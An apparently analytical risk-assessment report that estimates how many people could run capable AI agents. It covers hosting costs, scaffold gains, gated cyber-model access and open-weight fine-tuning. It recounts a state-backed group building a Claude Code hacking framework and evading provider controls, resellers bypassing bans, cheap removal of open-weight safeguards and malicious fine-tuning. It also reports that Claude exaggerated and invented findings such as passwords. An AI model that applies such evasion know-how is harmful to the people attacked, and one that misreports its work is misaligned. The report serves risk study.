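Anyone can download Kimi K3 for nothing, but a computer needs a great deal of memory to run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of which Moonshot stores in 4 bits each. Eight bits make a byte, so the weights should take up

$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 4}{8} = 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes},$$

or 1.4 terabytes. The actual files come to 1.56 terabytes because some parts of the model use 16 bits per parameter. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about 2% of that.

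Kimi K3's layers contain 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and the model activates only 16 of them for each token. But the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to be able to read any of them quickly. The laptop could in principle read the experts it needs from its disk for each token. According to Hyperstack, another hosting company, the model activates 104 billion parameters per token, which is nearly 60 gigabytes of data. A fast laptop disk reads perhaps 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take around eight seconds, or somewhat less if the laptop kept the most-used parts in memory. At that rate, the 100,000 tokens of output in the example above would take more than nine days.

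Rounding the weights more coarsely makes the files smaller but reduces the model's quality. Even the 1-bit version that Runpod mentions takes up 594 gigabytes. Hobbyists are looking for other ways to run models this large. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* proposes a machine, not yet built at the time, that would use second-hand server parts with a lot of ordinary memory, and estimates that it would generate three to six tokens a second. Laptops can run smaller models. Alibaba's popular Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and would need about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. This doesn't establish whether such a model is capable enough to be dangerous.

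Running Kimi K3 at a practical speed takes data-center hardware. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a free program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. Eight B300s have 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and the text it is working on. Eight of the slightly older B200s have 1.54 terabytes, which is not quite enough. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends 64 or more chips for companies serving many users at once.

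An individual can rent the hardware instead of buying it. Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for a server with eight B300s, billed by the second, plus about $100 a month for storage. Five hours on that server cost about $360, and four weeks of continuous use cost about $48,000. Runpod's guide allows an hour for setup, mostly for downloading the files and loading them into memory. Hyperstack got the model running on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour, at a discounted rate for spare capacity.

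Rental therefore lets people pay to use the hardware instead of buying it, and short jobs cost fairly little. Some technical work remains. vLLM labels its Kimi K3 instructions "hard", and Runpod warns that the server can appear frozen for half an hour while it loads the model. Still, somebody used to administering servers could follow either guide without knowing how to train a model.

A single agent would leave most of a server like this unused. In vLLM's tests on larger hardware, one user received 118 tokens a second without special acceleration. At that speed, an agent would produce about $6 worth of output an hour at Kimi K3's list price, while the server would rent for $72 an hour. Runpod advises customers with light or irregular traffic to pay by the token. People who rent a whole server for a few agents usually have another reason, such as to modify the model or to keep their prompts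 away from a provider.

### Starting an agent and running one for weeks

Installing mini-SWE-agent and giving it a task might take a programmer an afternoon, but getting a month of useful work out of an agent is much harder. The best public evidence on how much harder comes from OpenAI, whose staff do this for a living. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

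For a rough idea of what this means over a month, imagine a project made up of 25 pieces, each about six hours' work for a person. If an agent completes each piece 35% of the time, it has practically no chance of completing all 25 at the first attempt. Repeating each failed piece until it works would take about 71 attempts in total, which may be affordable. But someone, or some piece of software, has to recognise the failures. If the check misses one failure in ten, then of the pieces that pass,

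$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.1}{0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.1} \approx 16\%$$

are faulty, or about four out of 25. With no check at all, 16 of the 25 would be faulty. The calculation treats each attempt as an independent draw, which is too optimistic for work that the agent can't do at all, since it would fail at that every time.

In a long project, the operator mostly needs to be able to divide the work into pieces, write a reliable test for each one and notice when the agent is heading in the wrong direction. Hacking gives quick feedback, but an intruder can't retry indefinitely because every failed attempt may alert the defenders. An operator who doesn't understand the target won't know which attempts are likely to do so. In laboratory biology, a single attempt can take days and the result may be ambiguous.

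Long projects also cost more. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over twenty working days, that comes to $48,000 and $460,000. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so its researchers have less reason to economise than an outsider would. Even so, the median total is almost exactly what it costs to rent the Kimi K3 server for four weeks. Heavy use of capable agents for a month would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars.

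### How many people could do it

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who build agents, or of API customers across the industry. The available figures count downloads and copies, which are only loosely related to the number of people. One directory of software projects lists *mini-swe-agent* at about 1.36 million downloads a month in April 2026. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so one user can account for many downloads. If each user accounts for 10 to 100 a month, the program has roughly 14,000 to 140,000 users. Allowing for some duplicates, the 40,000 forks of Claude Code's source suggest that tens of thousands of people took an interest in that one scaffold within days.

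These counts cover people who used particular scaffolds, and far more people could use one. Tens of millions of people write software, and nearly all of them could install a free scaffold, open an API account and pay $10 for a small job. Commercial agents accept requests in plain language, so many people who can't program could start one too. Ten million is therefore a cautious estimate of how many people could start an agent.

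Fewer actors host a large model themselves, and download counts are little help in estimating how many do. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, according to news.baeke.info's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Models that small run on almost any computer, so most downloads don't show that anyone has the hardware or the money to run a model like Kimi K3.

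A hard task that lasts weeks takes more money and skill, so fewer people could build an agent to do it. If one in ten of the ten million could spend $50,000, and one in a hundred of those knew the field well enough to supervise the work, 10,000 people would remain. Both fractions are guesses, and changing either by a factor of ten gives 1,000 or 100,000 people. Some people who lack the money or the knowledge could team up with someone who has it. The estimate also assumes that the model they can get is strong enough for the task.

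The skill fraction will probably change, because a better model needs less supervision. OpenAI's agents completed 13% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks by themselves in March 2026 and 35% in October. At the March rate, the 25-piece project would have taken about 190 attempts instead of 71, and the operator would have had many more failures to catch.

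## How much capability a scaffold adds

The estimate that ten million people could start an agent assumed that their model was strong enough for the task. A good scaffold might make up for a weaker model, so more models could reach a given danger level and more people could get access to one of them. If scaffolds add little, the number of actors depends on who can get the strongest models.

### Compute-equivalent gain

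Benchmark points are a poor unit for comparing improvements, because a ten-point gain on a mathematics test isn't equivalent to a ten-point gain on a hacking test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed using training computation as a common unit. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the technique.

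Let $p(C, s)$ be the score of a model trained as efficiently as possible with computation $C$ and run in set-up $s$. Suppose a new technique changes the set-up from $s_0$ to $s_1$. Find the computation $C'$ for which

$$p(C', s_0) = p(C, s_1).$$

The compute-equivalent gain is then $C'/C$. For example, if a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and the model would have needed five times as much training computation to score 55% without it, the gain is 5.

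Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a technique let a smaller model beat a larger one. Such cases usually give only a lower bound on how much the technique adds. One example is LATS, a scaffold that tries several possible actions, tests the results and returns to the most promising ones. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a simple prompt. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much computation to train, so LATS added at least as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training computation. LATS also made each problem about 80 times as expensive to run. At that rate, the $10 job in the previous section would cost $800, which is still trivial compared with the cost of a training run ten times larger.

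The survey covers five kinds of technique: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Epoch AI's summary of the same title gives the main result as gains equivalent to multiplying training computation by 5 to 20, for less than 1% of the cost. Elsewhere it gives a range of 5 to 30, and the most expensive techniques cost up to about a tenth as much as pre-training.

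That headline is weaker evidence about scaffolds than it seems. All the tool and data techniques in the survey involved fine-tuning, so they weren't purely scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues had enough data to estimate a gain for only one of the techniques they classed as scaffolding, LATS. Gains are hard to estimate partly because a scaffold may let a model do something it couldn't do at all before, such as operate laboratory equipment. A model without the scaffold scores zero on such a task however much computation its developer uses, so no $C'$ exists.

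The gains also varied a lot between tests. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt helped as much as increasing training computation more than 26-fold on one set of language tests, but about as much as doubling it on some others. Extra training computation tends to make a model better at nearly everything, while many of these techniques help with only a few kinds of task.

### A tenfold gain in months

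When training computation grows $g$-fold a year, a compute-equivalent gain of $G$ is worth

$$12 \times \frac{\ln G}{\ln g}$$

months of growth. At the fivefold yearly growth of recent years, a tenfold gain is worth about 17 months. Developers improve their algorithms at the same time, which makes progress faster and the gain worth fewer months. The table combines fivefold growth in computation with two of the estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier.

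| Compute-equivalent gain | Months, computation alone | Months, with 2.7-fold better algorithms a year | Months, with 6-fold better algorithms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 17 | 11 | 8 |
| 20 | 22 | 14 | 11 |

A tenfold gain would therefore let someone with a model about a year old do what otherwise takes a new one. People with older or smaller models could then reach a harmful capability about a year earlier, though the gain wouldn't help them catch up with the leading developer, who can use the same scaffold on the new model.

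Outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation for the leading closed models of 2026 because there are no public figures for their training computation. Recent studies compare success rates and running costs instead, and their findings differ on how much scaffolds matter.

### Studies that found large effects

Gundlach and colleagues used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of AI agents' accuracy and running costs. Their data covers 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. The leaderboard's organisers typically ran a model in both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the test. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues equate that to roughly two years of progress, because better algorithms cut the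 price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that, after accounting for the test and the price of the run, scaffolds explained more of the remaining variation in accuracy than models did. On GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks such as finding facts online and reading files, any two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order when the scaffold changed. The researchers call the work a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out the data analysis under their guidance.

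*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on 139 GAIA questions, with five models, three scaffolds and three attempts at each question. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before carrying it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater but only 56% with ReAct. GPT-5.5's scores on those questions differed by at most 6 percentage points between scaffolds.

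The 28-point difference for Opus probably overstates how much a scaffold's structure can add. It excludes runs affected by a technical fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as wrong answers. ReAct also had a different set of tools from the other two scaffolds, which performed about equally well with Opus. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning, so a scaffold that made them plan may have been more useful than usual.

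Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the easier questions, the largest difference between scaffolds did fall from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, to 3 points for Opus. But on the harder questions, the largest difference was between 22 and 28 points for all three models.

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the team that runs the leaderboard, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code. Correcting grading errors raised the Claude Code score to 95%. But the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code.

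*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a corrected version of the test, and the difference for Opus 4.5 mostly disappeared. It scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks out of 39. But how well CORE-Agent worked still depended on the model. Opus 4.6 solved every task in it, while GPT-5.4 scored 51% in it and 95% in OpenAI's Codex.

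### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The best-known recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. An agent scores well by solving the games in few moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in a scaffold that uses features OpenAI designed for its models. These best scores come from different settings for how long the model reasons. At the longest setting, the model scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 98.6% in the other, and at the "low" setting it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

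The standard scaffold passes on only the notes that the model writes down. The better scaffold also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compacts the history as Codex does. On games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, these features halved the number of tokens. The full test at the longest setting cost about $17,000 with the better scaffold, compared with $26,000 with the standard one.

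OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game afresh every time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves from the prompt once the history passed a set length. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output sixfold.

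But a change of model made an even bigger difference. Sol's official score was 7.8%, and Astra reached 62.7% in the standard scaffold.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) measured how much hypothetical attackers could improve a hacking agent with a fixed computing budget for improving and running it. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent searches a deliberately vulnerable system for a hidden piece of text. Small budgets produced substantial improvements, especially when one attempt didn't affect the next, which is often not the case in real intrusions. The budget also covered adapting the agent beforehand, so the improvement may not all be due to the scaffold.

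### Studies that found small effects

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do by themselves, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In February 2026, METR checked whether using its own scaffolds instead of commercial ones made it underestimate models. It ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold, in which helper models propose several actions and rate them before the agent acts.

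To see whether any difference could be due to chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Codex may have been slightly worse. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

METR's tests may have put the commercial scaffolds at a disadvantage. Companies design them for programmers who check on the work, but METR's agents worked alone. Even though there was no user, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more if the user wanted.

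Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the 100-line mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of these combinations unchanged, a control that most comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks in their version of SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. The table shows how many of these tasks each of four models solved, with commas separating repeat runs.

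| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

No scaffold brought a Qwen model close to Opus 5.5. The best run of Qwen3.8-27B, the laptop-sized model mentioned earlier, solved 20 tasks, while the worst Opus run solved 36. On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models.

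Some models' scores did differ between scaffolds. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The likely reason is a small flaw in OpenCode, which didn't ask the model to continue when its reply exceeded the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

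*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reached a similar result with three open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model's share would probably have been larger if the comparison had also included much weaker models.

### Why the findings differ

Any such comparison measures the difference between two scaffolds, so a poor baseline makes the other scaffold look better. The standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discards reasoning that Astra could have used. METR's scaffolds already gave the model a command line, a loop and plenty of tokens, which left less to improve. Liu and Han mention an extreme case from another study, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge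 that their results depend on the general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline, and that many of the other scaffolds would look far better compared with a scaffold that had no tools.

The biggest gains therefore seem to come from giving a model something it lacks, such as a tool or access to its earlier reasoning. Adding features to a scaffold that already works has much less effect. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* likewise finds that a scaffold's complexity doesn't predict how well it performs.

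Studies also disagree because some measure cost and others measure success. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, measured both, using two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, but tokens per solved task differed by up to about 40-fold between scaffolds. Someone could cite this experiment as evidence for a huge effect or for almost none. The difference in dollars was probably smaller than 40-fold, since the token counts include cheap cached input, and the scaffolds don't all count tokens the same way.

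Much of the disagreement about variance comes from how the studies measured performance. Gundlach and colleagues compared accuracy at a given price, so a scaffold that wastes tokens scores poorly even if the agent succeeds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* counted only successes, so its scores don't reflect token use, even though Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

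A scaffold that raises the success rate can bring a weaker model up to the danger level, while one that lowers the cost lets more people afford a model that is already there. If a new scaffold cut the cost of a month-long project from $50,000 to $500, money would hardly limit anyone, and the earlier estimate of 10,000 capable people would rise to 100,000. But only someone who starts with a very wasteful scaffold could save that much. The largest cost difference among the three scaffolds that Liu and Han tested was three- to fourfold.

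The choice of task matters too. A model that already solves nearly everything can't improve much, however good the scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues adjust for this with the logit of the success rate $p$,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

on which a rise from 50% to 70% counts about the same as a rise from 90% to 95.5%. Opus 5.5 solved over 93% of Liu and Han's easier tasks in every scaffold, so those tasks could hardly have revealed a large effect. It had more room on the 45 hard ones, though, and the scaffold made no clear difference there either.

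Memory probably matters more in long tasks. An agent can often fix a bug before its context window fills up, while ARC-AGI-3 requires it to remember what it learned many moves ago. Breaking into a large network over several days is more like ARC-AGI-3, so programming tests may understate how much a good scaffold helps with such an attack. Vats and Golev included six security tasks, but each scaffold succeeded in only one or two of twelve attempts, so the tasks were too hard to reveal much.

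Some scaffolds are also tuned too closely to the benchmarks used to test them. Nadgir and colleagues describe how developers watch an agent fail on a benchmark and then adjust the prompts, tools or time limits. These changes raise the score but may not help with other tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that specialised scaffolds make agents more capable in general. It's less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker who wants to break into one kind of system only needs a scaffold that works on that kind.

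Some reported scaffold effects are noise. Liu and Han calculate that a study with 45 tasks has only about an even chance of detecting a real difference of 13 points. Most comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold once, but they cite a study in which repeated runs of the same agent differed by up to 6 points.

These studies suggest that a basic scaffold with the right features brings out most of a model's ability on programming tasks. On long tasks that depend on memory, a missing scaffold feature can keep a model from using much of its ability. None of these studies shows a scaffold making a weak model as good as a leading one across many kinds of task.

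### Agent skill in the weights

Developers now do in training much of what scaffolds used to do. METR found early evidence of this in a 2024 elicitation experiment that tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks. In the same basic scaffold, the model succeeded on 5% of tasks after pre-training alone, while the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded on 30%. This improvement was about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

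METR then tried to get more out of the June version. It improved the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. Success rose another 8 points, to 38%, but the increase could have been due to chance. AutoGPT did worse than METR's basic scaffold. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so that model's 5% is probably too low. METR expected that others could find further improvements, particularly with full access to the weights.

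Liu and Han found something similar with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5. They removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its command line in another, and also tried a version of the program from a year earlier. Each time, the number of tasks the model solved changed by at most one. The model could evidently do the work with the tools that remained.

Another claim is that developers train models inside their own scaffolds, so that a model works best in its developer's product. OpenAI confirms part of this, saying that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, as in ChatGPT and Codex. Gundlach and colleagues think it possible that Anthropic does something similar with Claude Code.

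If this kind of training tied models closely to one scaffold, they would do worse in others, and sometimes they do. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's records lost as much as 29 points in another, and GPT-5.4 did far better in Codex than in CORE-Agent. But Opus 5.5 had no clear advantage in Claude Code on the hard programming tasks, and METR found no advantage for Claude Code or Codex. Models may depend on a few features that were present in training, such as access to their own earlier reasoning, and work about equally well in any scaffold that has them. OpenAI offers those features to outside programmers through its API and recommends using them.

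Training models in agent skills makes agents easier to build. Someone with a capable model no longer needs an elaborate scaffold to make it plan, use a command line or recover from mistakes. They can download a short program that provides whatever else the agent needs.

It also makes the choice of model matter more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that mini-SWE-agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5. If the skill is mostly in the weights, a beginner with a strong model may already have most of a capable agent, while even a clever programmer can do little with a weak one. In the notation of the first section, $C_h(m,s)$ then depends mainly on $m$, as long as $s$ is a reasonable scaffold. The scaffolding threshold falls for people who can get a strong model, but others still can't reach it.

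Gundlach and colleagues still expect scaffolds to remain important, and perhaps to become more so as agents take on longer tasks with many models working together. They also consider that scaffolds may matter less if future models write whatever tools they need. ARC Prize saw some of this when it let Astra run code while playing. For a maze game with moving guards, the model wrote its own programs to find routes, plan fights and predict the guards' patrols.

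### Better scaffolds for released models

Somebody may find a better scaffold after a model's release, even if today's scaffolds leave little room for improvement on familiar tasks. According to the survey, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23.2% of a set of programming problems in SWE-agent and 38.8% in another scaffold, Agentless, with no change to the model.

ARC-AGI-3 may be a more dramatic example. Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16%, but Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model finished every level in an open-source scaffold. Strands Agents built on *PRO-LONG* (2026), a method in which the scaffold records every observation, action and result in a file, and the model searches the file with code. The claim comes from the scaffold's developer and covers 25 games, apparently the public ones, whereas the official score comes from games that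 ARC Prize doesn't publish. The scaffold could therefore have added much less than 70 points. ARC Prize also points out that its human players had no such tools.

Let $S_t$ be the set of scaffolds that people know how to build at time $t$. The most that anyone can get from model $m$ towards harm $h$ is

$$\max_{s \in S_t} C_h(m, s).$$

As people publish new scaffolds and keep the old ones, $S_t$ grows and this maximum can only stay the same or rise. A model that was safely below the danger level at release could later cross it without further training. Falling computation prices have a similar effect, since more people each year can afford a scaffold that needs 80 times as much computation.

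Epoch AI recommends a safety buffer for this reason, meaning that developers should apply restrictions before a model reaches the danger level in their own tests. If $b$ is the improvement they expect from later scaffolds and other techniques, they would release the model without restrictions only if

$$\max_{s \in S_0} C_h(m, s) + b < D_h,$$

where $S_0$ contains the scaffolds known at release. The difficulty is choosing $b$. METR's work on GPT-4 in 2024 would suggest a small value, and the results on ARC-AGI-3 a very large one. The developer of a closed model can test it again when a better scaffold appears and tighten the rules for using it. With published weights, the developer has to choose $b$ before the release and can't correct it afterwards.

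## Ways to get a capable model without training one

How much a model's developer can do about a dangerous agent depends on how the agent's builder got the model. The builder may have an ordinary API account, or special permission to use a model with fewer restrictions. They may have downloaded an open-weight model and perhaps trained it a little further. Or they may have trained their own model on a stronger model's answers, or stolen a closed model's weights.

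### Ordinary API access

Almost anyone with a payment card can open an account with a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI if they live in a country it serves. The 200-call job in the earlier example costs about $10 on Claude Fable 5.2.

The provider can see most of what such an agent does, because the scaffold resends the agent's history, including the output of earlier commands, to the provider at every call. The provider also knows which account and payment method the customer used. It can screen requests as they arrive, refuse some of them and close the account.

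Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking group that partly evaded these controls. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says that the Chinese state sponsors it. The group built its own framework around Claude Code rather than training a model, and connected the framework to security-testing tools, most of them open-source.

An operator chose each target. Copies of the agent then surveyed the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. An operator then decided whether to go ahead. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Inside a network, the agent collected passwords, moved to other systems and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions,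 chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity lasted so long. The traffic reached several operations per second, which showed that a program was doing most of the work. Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified the victims. The bans cut the agent off from its model, but they couldn't undo the break-ins, and the group had apparently given other teams its access to some networks.

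Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could see only the traffic to Claude, so the humans may have done more work elsewhere than the estimate allows for. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. GTG-1002 was well funded and professionally organised, so its success is weak evidence about what amateurs could do. Still, a state-backed group chose to build on a model that someone else had trained. A later Anthropic report on misuse, from September 2026, covers 37 labelled groups, though some of them may not have built agents.

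Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers who get around such restrictions with large networks of fraudulent accounts, replacing each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. So although a provider can close an account in minutes, it may struggle to keep a determined customer out.

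### Gated access

A provider can also reserve its most dangerous capabilities for users it has vetted. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it withheld from general release because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the outside organisations that got access at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

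In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

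Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Individuals can get only the lowest level, which is for defensive work, after Anthropic checks a government identity document and possibly a live selfie. Organisations that test defences by attacking them can have up to 75 users at the middle level. The highest level, for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, allows 25 users per organisation, and the US government takes part in the review. Anthropic is moving Glasswing members to this level, so if all 200 or so use their full allowance, about 5,000 people will have it.

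Price does not keep unvetted customers from using the current gated model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists it at the same price as Fable 5.2 and states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas, so ordinary and vetted customers get different capabilities from the same weights.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, introduced in May 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). In August, OpenAI added two levels of access (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives defenders general-purpose models with fewer restrictions, and individuals, companies and governments can apply. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity, including exploit development, and only organisations can currently apply.

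OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue removes OpenAI's filters around the model, but Sol still refuses most such requests because OpenAI trained it to. OpenAI trained many of those refusals out of GPT-5.6-Cyber.

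On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Daybreak Red customers and planned to give the rest access over the following weeks. According to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, OpenAI rates the model "Critical" in cybersecurity and used it to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Red customers need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI accepts API requests for it only from network addresses they have registered.

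Anthropic keeps vetted users' prompts and outputs for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access at any time. A government can also withdraw access, as the US government did in 2026 when it used export controls to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

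Both companies are under pressure to admit more people. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals are in Daybreak, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

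Every new user is another person who might misuse the model or lose control of an account. If that happened with one user in 10,000, a programme with 5,000 users would probably have no such case, while one with 500,000 would have about 50.

### Open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model without applying or giving their name. Running Kimi K3 on a rented server costs about $72 an hour, and doing the 200-call job through a hosting company costs about $9. The hosting company can see the prompts and close the account, but the customer can move to another company or rent a server. The model's developer doesn't see how the model is being used unless it is also the host.

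The developer can't withdraw the model either, because other people will still have copies after it takes the files off its website. It can forbid certain uses in the licence, but it would have to find out who was breaking the rules before it could enforce them.

The filters around Fable 5.2 run on the provider's computers, separately from the model. A downloaded model comes without such filters. Its only safeguards are the refusals that its developer trained into the weights, and the user can change the weights. Removing the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was cheap.

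### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

A short round of extra training takes very little computation. Training uses roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so training it on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 80 novels, would take

$$6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{7} \approx 6 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}.$$

This computation is about one three-millionth of what GPT-4's training run took, and would cost about $14 on H100 chips at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. The actual cost would be higher, because a model this large needs dozens of these chips, training needs more memory than running the model, and first attempts often go wrong. The total would probably still be hundreds or a few thousand dollars.

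That may be enough to change how a model behaves, but teaching it a difficult new skill usually costs more. At Kimi K3's prices, 10,000 reinforcement-learning attempts at a task like the 200-call job would cost $90,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks or training on the results.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested this kind of training by trying to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the method, which the researchers call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they selected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning while the model could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a programming agent on capture-the-flag exercises.

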